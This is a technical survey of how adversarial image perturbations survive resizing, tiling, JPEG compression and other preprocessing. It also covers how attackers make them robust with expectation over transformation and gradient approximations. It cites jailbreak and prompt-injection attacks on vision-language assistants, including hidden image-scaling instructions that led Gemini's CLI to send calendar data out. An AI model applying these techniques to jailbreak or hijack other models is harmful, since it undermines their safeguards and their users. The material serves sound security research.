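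They took 3,000 photographs of 300 people, each 1024 × 1024 pixels, and ran three attacks: LowKey and MIM with a budget of 8, and TIP-IM with a budget of 12. They tested seven face detectors with area interpolation, then four interpolation methods with one detector. An attack succeeded if the similarity between the face embeddings fell below the system's threshold for a match. They set each system's threshold so that the system would wrongly accept 5% of non-matching faces.

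When the attack and the target used the same detector, every attack succeeded on at least 99% of images. When the detectors differed, success rates ranged from almost unchanged to much lower. LowKey perturbations computed on crops from the detector MediaPipe succeeded on 100% of images when the target also used MediaPipe, but on 22% when it used OpenCV's detector. Those computed on OpenCV crops still succeeded on 95% when the target used MediaPipe.

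The success rates partly reflect the thresholds. LowKey perturbations computed with a third detector, MTCNN, gave an average similarity of −0.58 when the target also used MTCNN, 0.39 when it used OpenCV's detector, and 0.56 when it used the Dlib detector. By this measure, Dlib's crop weakened the attack more than OpenCV's, yet the attack succeeded on 96% of images with Dlib and only 66% with OpenCV. In the one set of comparisons where Croft and colleagues checked, how much the crops overlapped explained only about 15% of the variation in how far attacks weakened.

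Even a slight shift in the crop had a clear effect. The main tests reused the face region found in the original photograph. When MTCNN was run again on the attacked photograph, the perturbation itself moved the detected region slightly. The new and old regions overlapped by 93% to 94% (their shared area divided by their combined area). With the same model and detector, LowKey's average similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30, about half as far below zero.

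The interpolation method mattered much less. LowKey's average similarity stayed between −0.45 and −0.59 for every pairing of nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and area interpolation. The other two attacks, MIM and TIP-IM, were clearly weaker when they used nearest-neighbour interpolation during optimisation. MIM then barely worked, even if the target used the same method. TIP-IM's average similarity was 0.25 to 0.29, against −0.02 to 0.04 with any of the other three methods. The other pairings probably differed little largely because Croft and colleagues included the resizing step in the optimisation, which favours changes that survive shrinking, and applied anti-aliasing where it was relevant. A perturbation computed without any resizing could fare worse, especially if it has fine detail.

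Croft and colleagues then averaged the attack's objective over nine versions of the preprocessing at each step, five with different face crops and four with random resizing. Against OpenCV's detector, LowKey's success rose from 66% to 90%, MIM's from 69% to 89% and TIP-IM's from 84% to 90%. Their abstract reports an improvement of up to 27%, but the largest gain in success rate in their results is LowKey's 24 points. When the detectors matched, the attacks became somewhat weaker as measured by similarity, but their success rates did not fall. The crops in the optimisation and the test came from the same software library, so the gains may be smaller against an unfamiliar crop.

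The experiment shows that preprocessing alone can defeat a perturbation that otherwise works almost perfectly on the same model. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to assistants. A face detector chooses its crop from the picture's content, and a new crop changes the position, scale and visible area at once, while general-purpose assistants follow size rules that keep the whole picture. But Croft and colleagues' attacks were built with exact knowledge of the target model, and an attack that must also transfer to an unknown model would often be weaker even before preprocessing.

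### Tiling

Tiling gives the encoder several views of the same perturbation. In the earlier InternVL example, the encoder receives a 1024 × 1024 upload as nine tiles and a thumbnail. The tiles enlarge δ about 1.3 times and the thumbnail shrinks it about 2.3 times, so a feature four pixels wide becomes about five pixels wide in the tiles and less than two in the thumbnail. Fine detail may therefore survive in the tiles but not in the thumbnail, while broad features can survive in both.

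Tiling poses a different problem for the attacker. The standard attack adjusts δ so that the embedding of the whole picture resembles the goal, but the encoder processes each tile, a ninth of the picture, separately. The piece of δ in one tile may not resemble the goal at all by itself. The thumbnail shows the whole picture, so it is closer to the surrogate's input. The language model receives tokens from the nine tiles and the thumbnail, and some may carry evidence of the attacker's goal while others carry evidence of the real picture.

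A change can also vanish from both the tiles and the thumbnail. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested the tiled model VisualPRM-8B on images that its pipeline halved in size before cutting them into nine tiles, and shrank sixfold for a thumbnail. They built 20 pairs of images that differed visibly at full size, and in every pair the model received exactly the same data from both images. Another 20 changes of equal strength in the same areas, but with the wrong pattern, all left a difference in the data. These tests show what reaches the encoder, but they don't measure how often a transferred attack survives tiling.

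### Image-scaling attacks

Shrinking can also create an attack. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker hides one picture in another so that the hidden picture appears only when software shrinks the image. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, define the goal as finding the smallest change to a source image that makes its shrunken version match a chosen second image. The attack exploits aliasing. If the software ignores most pixels when it shrinks an image, the attacker needs to alter only the few it uses.

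These attacks depend closely on the preprocessing, not on how the model works. The shrunken image really does show the attacker's content, so even a perfectly robust model would report it. The attacks can also change a few pixels by a large amount, so they don't have to stay within a small perturbation budget. Lohn hid 1,000 images in larger ones of 2000 × 2000 pixels, targeting a classifier that shrinks its input to 299 × 299 without anti-aliasing. The classifier correctly identified the hidden image 86.6% of the time, about as often as it identified ordinary images. With anti-aliasing, this fell to 0.3%, and the classifier usually recognised the large image again. A second classifier, which shrank the same files to 224 × 224, never identified the hidden image.

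Deployed assistants have been vulnerable too. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits hid written instructions in images that looked harmless at full size. One such image caused Google's Gemini command-line tool, whose settings let it act without asking the user first, to send a user's calendar data to an outside address. The company also demonstrated image-scaling attacks on Gemini's web app and API, Google Assistant, Vertex AI Studio and the assistant Genspark. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, where shrinking is necessary, showing users the version that the model receives.

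Trail of Bits' results don't show that transferred perturbations survive on those services, because the model could read the hidden text without any adversarial effect. They do suggest that some of the services shrank images in a way that let fine patterns affect the smaller image, which could also have preserved or altered the fine parts of an ordinary perturbation. Researchers still study hidden instructions as a separate problem. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) tests whether a model misses an instruction in the original image but recovers it from a transformed copy.

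## What do compression and format conversion do to a perturbation?

Lossless formats such as PNG store every pixel value exactly, while lossy formats such as JPEG store some of the information only approximately to make files smaller. JPEG matters most here because it is the usual format for photographs and ChatGPT's app may convert uploads to it. Resizing changes a given perturbation in nearly the same way whatever the picture shows, but JPEG's effect depends on the picture, so the same δ can survive in one part of an image and vanish in another.

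### JPEG step by step

A JPEG encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. Brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. People see fine detail in colour less well than in brightness, so the encoder usually halves the width and height of the two colour channels, a step called chroma subsampling.

These two steps can already remove a perturbation. For example, a one-pixel checkerboard might raise red and blue by 8 and lower green by 8 in half its squares, and do the opposite in the rest. The colour changes cancel when the encoder averages each two-by-two group of pixels. Each pixel's brightness changes by only 1.4, because the red and blue changes offset most of the green change. A grey checkerboard, which changes all three values by 8 in the same direction, keeps its full strength at this stage.

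The encoder then divides each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values, subtracts 128 from every value, and applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT). This rewrites the block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform tone to the finest alternation. If s(x, y) is the value in column x and row y, the strength of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

S(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ s(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16),

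where all four indices run from 0 to 7, C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. The transform loses nothing, since the 64 coefficients determine the 64 values.

The loss occurs in the next stage, quantisation. The JPEG standard (ISO/IEC, 1993) specifies that the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size Q and rounds to the nearest whole number, and that the decoder multiplies this number by Q. Every coefficient therefore ends up at a multiple of its step size. Larger step sizes save more space but lose more detail.

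The JPEG standard's example table for brightness has a step of 16 for the block average and 99 for the highest frequency. The widely used libjpeg library roughly halves these at quality 75, to 8 and 50. According to ISO/IEC, halving the table's values usually gives a picture that is nearly indistinguishable from the original. The standard's colour table is coarser, with a step of 99 for 51 of its 64 frequencies. Other software may use different tables, so "quality 75" doesn't always mean the same thing.

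### A worked block

Take a block of plain mid-grey, whose coefficients are all zero after the encoder subtracts 128, and add a small grey perturbation. The formula gives these results at quality 75:

| Perturbation | Main coefficient | Step | Coefficient after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift of 4 | 32 | 8 | 32 |
| Highest-frequency pattern, peaking at 4 | 16.6 | 50 | 0 |
| One-pixel checkerboard, ±3 | 19.7 | 50 | 0 |
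| One-pixel checkerboard, ±4 | 26.3 | 50 | 50 |

The uniform shift survives unchanged because its coefficient, 32, is exactly four quantization steps. The highest-frequency pattern has a coefficient of 16.6, a third of its quantization step, so it rounds to zero and the pattern disappears.

The ±3 checkerboard disappears because its main coefficient is less than half a quantization step and rounds to zero. At ±4, the main coefficient is just over half a step, so it rounds up to a full step and nearly doubles, while the weaker coefficients round to zero. The decoded pattern peaks at about 12 in the middle of the block and fades to almost nothing at the corners. So JPEG can strengthen part of a perturbation, which simple averaging never does.

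### Why the picture matters

Real blocks aren't empty. If the picture contributes S to a coefficient and the perturbation contributes d, the difference that remains after decoding is

Q × [round((S + d)/Q) − round(S/Q)].

Suppose the highest-frequency pattern, with d = 16.6, lands on a block where S is 20. Without the perturbation, 20 rounds to zero. With it, the total is 36.6, which rounds to 50, so compression triples the perturbation's effect. This happens whenever S is between about 8.4 and 25. If S were equally likely to fall anywhere between two multiples of the step, the pattern would change the rounded value by 50 a third of the time and leave it unchanged otherwise, so its average strength would stay the same.

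In most photographs, however, the highest-frequency coefficients are close to zero, so fine patterns disappear more often than this calculation suggests. A fine pattern is more likely to cross a rounding boundary in textured areas such as grass than in a clear sky or the blank background of a screenshot. Unless pixels reach 0 or 255, a uniform shift by a whole number n survives on any block at this quality, because it changes the block-average coefficient by 8n, which is exactly n steps.

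### Rounding, other formats and repeated encoding

Even a lossless file normally stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but an optimiser can produce fractions. Saving the image rounds each value, which shifts it by at most half a level, or about 3% of a budget of 16. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* describes an attack, FRA-Attack, that avoids this rounding. It starts δ at zero and changes each value by exactly one level at a time, so δ always consists of whole numbers. Once an image's values are whole numbers, repeated PNG saves don't change them.

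Decoding a file doesn't add a new loss of this kind either. Encoding causes the loss, so an attacker who uploads a PNG avoids it unless the app or service re-encodes the image. GIF compression is lossless, but the format allows at most 256 colours per frame, so converting a photograph to GIF can change pixel values by more than the perturbation budget.

WebP has a lossless mode and a lossy one. The lossy mode predicts each block from its neighbours and quantises only the prediction errors, using smaller transform blocks than JPEG. The worked example therefore doesn't apply to it, though lossy WebP may still affect fine detail in a similar way. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared JPEG with JPEG 2000, which uses a different transform. Both made a classifier more accurate on adversarial images, and JPEG 2000 helped more. The paper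 attributes the gain mainly to compression suppressing high frequencies.

Transparency affects a perturbation only if the file has an alpha channel. If a service blends a half-transparent picture with a plain background, the picture and the perturbation both lose half their strength. If it drops the alpha values instead, the perturbation keeps its full strength.

Repeated JPEG encoding does little further harm if the quality and the block grid stay the same, because the coefficients are already multiples of their quantization steps. Changing the quality rounds them again. For example, a highest-frequency coefficient of 50 is preserved at quality 75 but becomes zero at quality 40, where libjpeg's step is 124. Resizing or cropping between two encodings also changes the coefficients so that they are no longer multiples of their steps. The reported ChatGPT upload, converted from a 2048-pixel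 PNG to a 1536-pixel JPEG, would have gone through a resize and at least one lossy encoding.

There appear to be no published measurements of how WebP conversion, transparency handling or repeated re-encoding affects transferred attacks on assistants. Most measurements cover a single JPEG encoding.

### From small budgets to closed assistants

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) ran an early test in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. They attacked the image classifier OverFeat with a single gradient step, then compressed the images at quality 75. The classifier was right on 58% of the original images.

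| Budget | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after the attack and JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG compression undid most of the damage at a perturbation budget of 1 but much less at 5 or 10. Dziugaite and colleagues wrote that they didn't yet understand why JPEG reversed the small perturbations, but they ruled out the explanation that any disturbance of the same size would reverse them. When they randomly shuffled JPEG's changes among the pixels and added them to the attacked images, accuracy fell from 23% to 7%.

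If a grey perturbation randomly raises or lowers each pixel by the full budget, its coefficients are typically about as large as the budget at every frequency. On an empty block, a coefficient survives quantisation only if it is at least half a step. The smallest step at quality 75 is 5, so at a budget of 1, a coefficient of typical size survives at none of the 64 frequencies. At budgets of 5, 10 and 16, it survives at 14, 25 and 39. Real perturbations aren't random and real blocks aren't empty, but the calculation helps explain why JPEG would remove a much larger share of a perturbation at small budgets than at the budget of 16 common in attacks on assistants.

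FRA-Attack uses that larger budget and handles frequency explicitly at two points in the optimisation. At the first, it applies a cosine transform along the surrogate's sequence of patch tokens, so "frequency" here means how quickly the tokens change from patch to patch, not how quickly pixels change. It skips the ten lowest frequencies, which mostly describe what the patches have in common, and picks the ten strongest of the rest. It then pulls these toward the corresponding features of the goal image, in addition to matching the usual whole-image embeddings.

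The attack also weakens fine detail in the gradient before each update, on the theory that this detail reflects quirks of the surrogate. It transforms the gradient into spatial frequencies and multiplies each by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for a uniform change to 1 for the finest detail. This leaves 35% of the gradient's strength at d = 0.5 and 3% at d = 0.9. The resulting perturbation still contains some fine detail, because each update uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient and so jumps abruptly wherever the sign changes.

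On a panel of six models without added preprocessing, the filter raised average success from 62.8% to 69.0%. A stronger filter, with an exponent of 3 instead of 1.5, reduced it to 53.5%, so removing too much fine detail also weakens the attack.

The developers processed 100 attacked images before sending them to three closed models. They compared FRA-Attack with M-Attack-V2, a successor to Li and colleagues' attack. The table gives success rates in per cent, with FRA-Attack first and M-Attack-V2 second. The top row comes from the main experiment with 1,000 images, because the preprocessing test has no results for unprocessed images.

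| Processing | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 64.5 | 44.5 / 37.9 | 50.8 / 47.5 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 80.0 / 70.7 | 48.0 / 35.0 | 55.0 / 45.0 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 29.0 / 21.0 | 3.0 / 5.0 | 22.0 / 13.0 |
| Centre crop to 0.9, re-enlarged | 83.0 / 67.0 | 59.0 / 47.0 | 63.0 / 51.0 |

JPEG compression made no clear difference. The rates moved by up to about six points in either direction, which is within the variation expected by chance with 100 images. The crop didn't weaken either attack and may have helped FRA-Attack on GPT-5.4. Both attacks use random crops during optimisation, which could explain why the crop didn't weaken them, though not why it would help.

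The smoothing did far more damage, even though it was mild. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and at the setting used here (σ = 0.5) the pixel itself keeps about 62% of the weight. This would reduce a one-pixel checkerboard of ±16 to about ±5, whereas JPEG at quality 75 would only reduce the checkerboard's main coefficient from 105 to 100. Smoothing weakens a given fine pattern by the same fraction however strong it is, while JPEG largely preserves patterns strong enough to survive its rounding.

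FRA-Attack's developers credit its gradient filter for its lead under preprocessing. But they didn't repeat the test without the filter, and M-Attack-V2, which has no such filter, also went through JPEG compression with little or no loss. The filter therefore doesn't seem necessary for surviving this level of compression.

*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) likewise found that JPEG compression and reduced bit depth, which rounds pixel values more coarsely, did little to stop transferable attacks on models that match images with text. Those attacks also altered the text, which image processing doesn't change, so the result is weaker evidence about the image perturbation alone.

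### When JPEG defeats the attack

*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) found the opposite for models that operate computers. These models receive a screenshot and an instruction and output the coordinates to click. MissClick perturbs the screenshot, also with a budget of 16. An untargeted attack succeeds if the click misses the correct element, and a targeted attack if the click lands on another element the attacker chose. The attacker has full access to the model, so no transfer is involved.

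Ran and Zhao attacked two open models, OS-Atlas and UGround, then applied JPEG at quality 75 or a blur to the finished images:

| Model and processing | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Accuracy on clean screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 75.1% | 44.9% | 84.2% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 19.6% | 4.6% | 79.3% |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 20.9% | 3.1% | 80.8% |
| UGround, none | 72.9% | 62.7% | 88.3% |
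| UGround, JPEG | 16.8% | 3.8% | 87.5% |
| UGround, blur | 13.1% | 2.3% | 87.7% |

The untargeted success rate after JPEG compression slightly overstates the attack's remaining effect. Compression also reduced OS-Atlas's accuracy on clean screenshots by 5 points, so it probably caused some of the missed clicks by itself.

The quality setting and perturbation budget are the same as in the FRA-Attack test, so the different outcomes more likely come from how each attack computes its perturbation. FRA-Attack uses three surrogates, random crops and a filtered gradient, all of which favour changes that work under varied conditions. MissClick follows the exact gradient of one model on one fixed image. Its perturbations also transferred poorly between the two models, with targeted success of 3.4% in one direction and 8.7% in the other. A perturbation that depends on the details of one model may also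 depend on the exact pixel values that JPEG changes.

Screenshots also differ from FRA-Attack's test images, which were photographs. Screenshots contain large flat areas, where the picture's own coefficients are near zero and JPEG can round a weak perturbation away. FRA-Attack's developers say the method isn't designed for screenshots full of text.

The definition of success probably matters less, because MissClick's success rate also collapsed in the untargeted setting, where any miss counted as a success. Its targeted setting is stricter than FRA-Attack's test. A targeted click has to land on a specific element, which typically covers under 1% of the screen, while FRA-Attack needs only a caption that resembles the goal image's. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

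Neither attack's optimisation included JPEG compression. An attacker can include it by using a differentiable approximation of JPEG, and Ran and Zhao caution that their results don't establish robustness to such an attack. The same caution applies to using compression as a deliberate defence.

### Compression before the attack

Compression can also make a model easier to fool. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) compressed each image x before adding the perturbation δ. The classifier therefore received C(x) + δ instead of C(x + δ), where C is compression, so compression did not weaken δ.

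They explain the effect through the classifier's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They sampled nearby variations of 100 correctly classified images and compressed them at qualities from 95 down to 10. As quality fell, the average margin shrank and the classifier assigned fewer of the variations to the correct class. Compression had removed some of the evidence for the correct class, so a smaller perturbation could change the classifier's answer.

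The size of the effect is uncertain. On the CIFAR-100 image set, a single-step attack with a perturbation budget of 0.02 (on a scale from 0 to 1) left a ResNet-18 classifier with 42.1% accuracy on uncompressed images and 38.2% on compressed ones. At a budget of 0.06, accuracy was 10.0% and 8.5%, respectively. Elsewhere, Evans and colleagues describe a much larger drop, from 23.4% to 8.5%, but their comparison across budgets suggests that these two figures may come from different budgets.

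Compressing the images after the attack instead of before it had the opposite effect, raising ResNet-18's accuracy from 23.4% to 45.9%, still well below its 79.3% on clean images.

A service compresses an upload after the perturbation has been added, so the amplifying effect doesn't mean that its compression strengthens an attack. The effect applies when compression comes first, as when an attacker adds a perturbation to a JPEG photograph and uploads the result as a PNG. This order is common in research because, as Dziugaite and colleagues pointed out, most image collections consist of JPEG files. Success rates published from such research already include any amplification.

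## How does optimising over random transformations help a perturbation survive?

An attacker who expects a service to process an image can include the processing when computing the perturbation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the general method, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker rarely knows exactly what the service will do, so EOT uses a set T of possible transformations, such as resizing by different amounts, and a probability for each. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

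minimise 𝔼ₜ∼T [ L( F(t(x + δ)) ) ], with every pixel change at most ε.

𝔼 is the average over transformations t drawn from T. L is the loss, which is low when the surrogate F gives the answer the attacker wants. For an attack on embeddings, L could be the negative cosine similarity to the goal. The standard attack is the special case in which the only transformation in T leaves the image unchanged.

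The original version of EOT penalises the average visible difference between the clean and perturbed images after the transformation, rather than setting a fixed limit per pixel. This penalty also makes sense when t renders a texture on a three-dimensional object. Later attacks on image files usually keep the fixed limit per pixel.

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 images with the Inception v3 classifier, choosing a random wrong class as the target for each. Their random transformations combined rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, shifts, brightness changes and noise. They then applied 1,000 new random transformations to each finished image, and the classifier gave the target class 96.4% of the time on average. They also printed a plastic turtle with an adversarial texture, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They computed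 the perturbations on the same classifier they tested, so these results show that perturbations can survive transformations, but not that they transfer to other models.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two pixels. Changing the first by a and the second by b raises the model's score for the attacker's answer by 6a − b. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8, the best choice is (8, −8), which raises the score by 56. But if the service averages the two pixels, as it might when shrinking an image, the changes cancel and the score doesn't rise at all.

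Now suppose the attacker thinks the service is as likely to average the pixels as to leave them alone. After averaging, both pixels change by (a + b)/2, so the score is 2.5a + 2.5b. The average over the two cases is

½(6a − b) + ½(2.5a + 2.5b) = 4.25a + 0.75b.

Both weights are positive, so the best choice is now (8, 8).

| Perturbation | Score if unprocessed | Score if averaged | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
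| (8, −8) | 56 | 0 | 28 |
| (8, 8) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Robustness lowers the attack's score on the unprocessed image by 16 points, or 29%, because the second pixel now works against the attack there. Whether this matters depends on the score the attack needs. If it needs 30, (8, 8) succeeds with or without averaging, but if it needs 50, (8, 8) fails either way, and the attacker would have done better to ignore averaging and hope that it didn't happen.

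EOT optimises the average case, so it doesn't protect against every transformation in T. If the attacker assigns averaging a probability of p, the weight on b is 3.5p − 1, which is positive only when p is above about 29%. At 25%, the best choice is still (8, −8), which has a mean score of 42 against 40 for (8, 8) but fails completely whenever the service averages the pixels.

Athalye and colleagues report the same trade-off with real images, where surviving a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Surviving rotation alone takes a smaller perturbation than surviving rotation, shifts and rescaling together. If the perturbation's size is limited, the attacker has to accept a weaker effect. For some sets T, no perturbation can survive every transformation. For example, none can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

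### Estimating the gradient

T usually contains far too many transformations to try all of them. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate that gradient from a sample of transformations. At each step, the attacker draws a few transformations, computes the gradient through each one and the surrogate, and averages the results.

In the two-pixel example, the gradient for the second pixel is −1 if the image is unprocessed and 2.5 if the service averages it, so its true mean is 0.75. A single draw has the wrong sign half the time, but averaging ten draws reduces that to about 5%.

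The attacker also needs to draw new random transformations at every step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied a classifier that randomly enlarged each 299-pixel image to as much as 330 pixels and then padded it. The designers of this defence had attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizings and paddings, and it still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner drew new resizings and paddings at each step and reduced this accuracy to zero with a perturbation budget of about 8. They concluded that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set.

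### Steps without useful gradients

Resizing and cropping are weighted sums of pixels, so their gradients are easy to compute. JPEG is harder because it rounds coefficients. A slight change to a coefficient usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to adjust the perturbation. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which develops perturbations to stop people's photos from being used to make deepfakes, confirmed this at JPEG qualities of 50, 75 and 90.

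The simplest remedy is the straight-through estimator. The attacker compresses the image normally but computes the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. *MetaCloak-JPEG* found that this gave a non-zero gradient at every pixel at JPEG qualities of 75 and 90. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner generalised the idea as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker replaces a hard-to-differentiate step with a smooth approximation, but only when computing the gradient. For JPEG, they computed the gradient as if the image had not been compressed at all. This was accurate enough to defeat JPEG as a defence, since a compressed image closely resembles the original. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations.

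Another option is to replace rounding with a smooth curve. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) describes two such curves for attacks on images that social networks compress. One of them adds the cube of the rounding error back to the rounded value:

round(z) + (z − round(z))³.

The cubic curve differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, when z is halfway between two whole numbers. Its slope is 3(z − round(z))². In the earlier JPEG example, the highest-frequency pattern had a coefficient of 16.6 and a quantisation step of 50, so z is 0.33. True rounding has a slope of zero there, the cubic curve has a slope of 0.33, and the straight-through estimator uses 1. With either approximation, the attacker therefore has a gradient to follow in strengthening the pattern until it is large enough to survive. But if the coefficient starts at exactly zero,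 the cubic curve's slope is also zero, and only the straight-through estimator gives the attacker a direction.

A bad approximation of the transformations can make an attack look much weaker than it could be. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, attacked a classifier that applies a random series of transformations to every image. The classifier was right on 87.4% of clean images. Attacks with exact gradients reduced this to 26.1%, and attacks that ignored the transformations when computing the gradient reduced it to 41.3%. Attacks that used small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations reduced it only to 65.3%. Those networks could hardly imitate a crop, for example, because each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away.

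### Input diversity

Random transformations can also help a perturbation transfer to a different model. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used them to try to stop iterative attacks from overfitting to the surrogate. At each step, their method has a 50% chance of enlarging the 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 329 pixels and padding it to 330 before computing the gradient. Otherwise, it uses the image unchanged. It draws only one version per step, so it doesn't average gradients as EOT does, but the effects of different draws accumulate over the steps.

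Input diversity raised an iterative attack's success on Inception v3 from 20.8% to 53.8%, using a ResNet-152 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 15. Success on the surrogate rose only from 99.1% to 99.2%. The test images were already 299 pixels wide, and the experiment added no preprocessing before the target, so the gain came from better transfer.

Xie and colleagues point out that EOT is designed to make perturbations robust to transformations and doesn't address overfitting. But EOT is mathematically close to their method. A transformation followed by a network is a slightly different network, so a perturbation that works under many transformations has in effect already transferred between many models. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner use this argument to treat a classifier that randomly transforms its inputs as an ensemble.

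A technique that helps a perturbation transfer to other models doesn't necessarily help it survive processing. Of four known techniques for improving transfer that were added to the attack on that kind of classifier, only one consistently helped, and the other three made the attack weaker.

Input diversity may also help less with vision-language models than with classifiers. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) computed perturbations on BLIP-2 and tested them on three other open models, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Adding input diversity or any of four other transfer techniques helped little.

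### Why experiments rarely separate the two benefits

Separating survival from transfer requires two tests, one on the surrogate with preprocessing and one on the target without it, but most studies run only one. Croft and colleagues' gains from averaging over face crops were in survival, because the model stayed the same. Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which treats input transformations as one of six families of transfer attack, measures only transfer.

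The purpose of the transformations isn't always clear from the formula either. *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) sums its objective over several resized and shuffled copies of the image, much as EOT would, but does so to make the attack generalise better.

Xie and colleagues also tested both benefits together by running their method against three leading defences from a 2017 competition, all of which process the image before classifying it. The table gives success rates, with and without input diversity, for an attack that uses momentum (a running average of past gradients).

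| Defence | Processing | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| TsAIL | Denoising network | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| iyswim | Random resizing and padding | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| Anil Thomas | JPEG, rotation, shifting, zooming and others | 46.6% | 64.4% |

The gain was largest against iyswim, which uses the same kind of transformation as the attack. This suggests that the gain came partly from the perturbation surviving better. But the defences also use different networks, and the experiment didn't test those networks without the processing, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from better survival.

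Researchers can run neither test on closed assistants. *Mosaic* (2026) describes an attack that uses crops during optimisation to make commercial models comply with harmful requests. Moderate crop settings worked best on GPT-4o. Small crops concentrated the changes in limited regions, while larger ones gave broader, smoother perturbations. Smoother perturbations should survive shrinking better, but larger crops also show the surrogates more of the picture, which might improve transfer. The GPT-4o results fit either explanation, and the same problem applies to the random crops in Li and colleagues' attack.

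*Mosaic* also compressed or blurred the finished images before sending them to the commercial model. Both reduced the attack's success without stopping it, and blurring reduced it more than JPEG compression did, as in the tests of FRA-Attack.

### When T doesn't match the service

EOT gives no guarantee for transformations outside T. The match needn't be exact, since Athalye and colleagues modelled printing and photography only crudely and their turtle still worked. But a perturbation that survives one kind of processing may fail under another. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested an attack that makes the open model Qwen-VL ignore its safety instructions:

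| Processing | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Mild noise (σ = 0.02) | 91% |
| Stronger noise (σ = 0.05) | 19% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 6% |
| Blur, 3 × 3 pixels | 9% |
| Centre crop to 90%, resized back | 7% |

An attacker who checked only mild noise would think this perturbation was robust, yet even high-quality JPEG almost eliminates its effect.

For assistants, scale is likely to be a common mismatch. Xie and colleagues' random resizing enlarges an image by at most about 10%, while GPT-4o and InternVL change the size of a 1024-pixel square image by much more. An attacker could widen T to include such changes, but the same budget would then have to cover more cases.

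### Noisy gradients and computing cost

Sampling makes the gradient noisy, and the noise can make EOT fail even when a successful perturbation exists. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner showed this on a second, carefully tuned classifier that also transforms its input at random. It correctly classified 89.0% of images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a standard photo collection. Plain EOT with a budget of 16 reduced this only to 70.8%, while their improved attack reduced it to 6.3% with the same budget.

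The improved attack changes the loss and the way it computes gradients through the network, so that the sampled gradients agree more closely. It also uses an optimiser that combines several kinds of momentum. Both parts mattered, since the new optimiser with the old loss left accuracy at 23%, and the new loss and gradients without momentum left it at 51%. The improved attack had a much smaller advantage over plain EOT on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel images, where it left accuracy at 29.9% compared with 33.8% for plain EOT.

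In theory, noisier gradients require more optimisation steps. For a smooth, convex problem with a suitable step size, the error after N steps shrinks roughly as 1/N + σ/√N, where σ measures how much the sampled gradients vary. When the second term dominates, halving the error takes four times as many steps. Neural networks aren't convex, so this is only a guide, but the improved attack did need more than 1,000 steps before its results levelled off.

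More draws per step reduce the noise but increase the computation proportionally. An attack with 300 steps and three surrogates computes 900 gradients per image with one draw per step, and 9,000 with ten. The attacker can do all of this offline before sending anything to the service, so the added computation limits how many images they can prepare more than whether they can attack at all.

### When random resizing weakens transfer

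Researchers often leave input diversity on by default, assuming that it improves transfer. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, found that it can do the opposite, depending on how the surrogate was trained. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed images so that it becomes harder to fool. They computed untargeted perturbations on each with a budget of 16 and tested them on four other classifiers:

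| Surrogate | Without input diversity | With input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 65.7% |

Input diversity lowered the adversarially trained surrogate's performance by 10.3 percentage points on average, though that surrogate was still the better one. The drop ranged from about 5 points to 16, depending on the target. It was smaller on CIFAR-10 and nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes.

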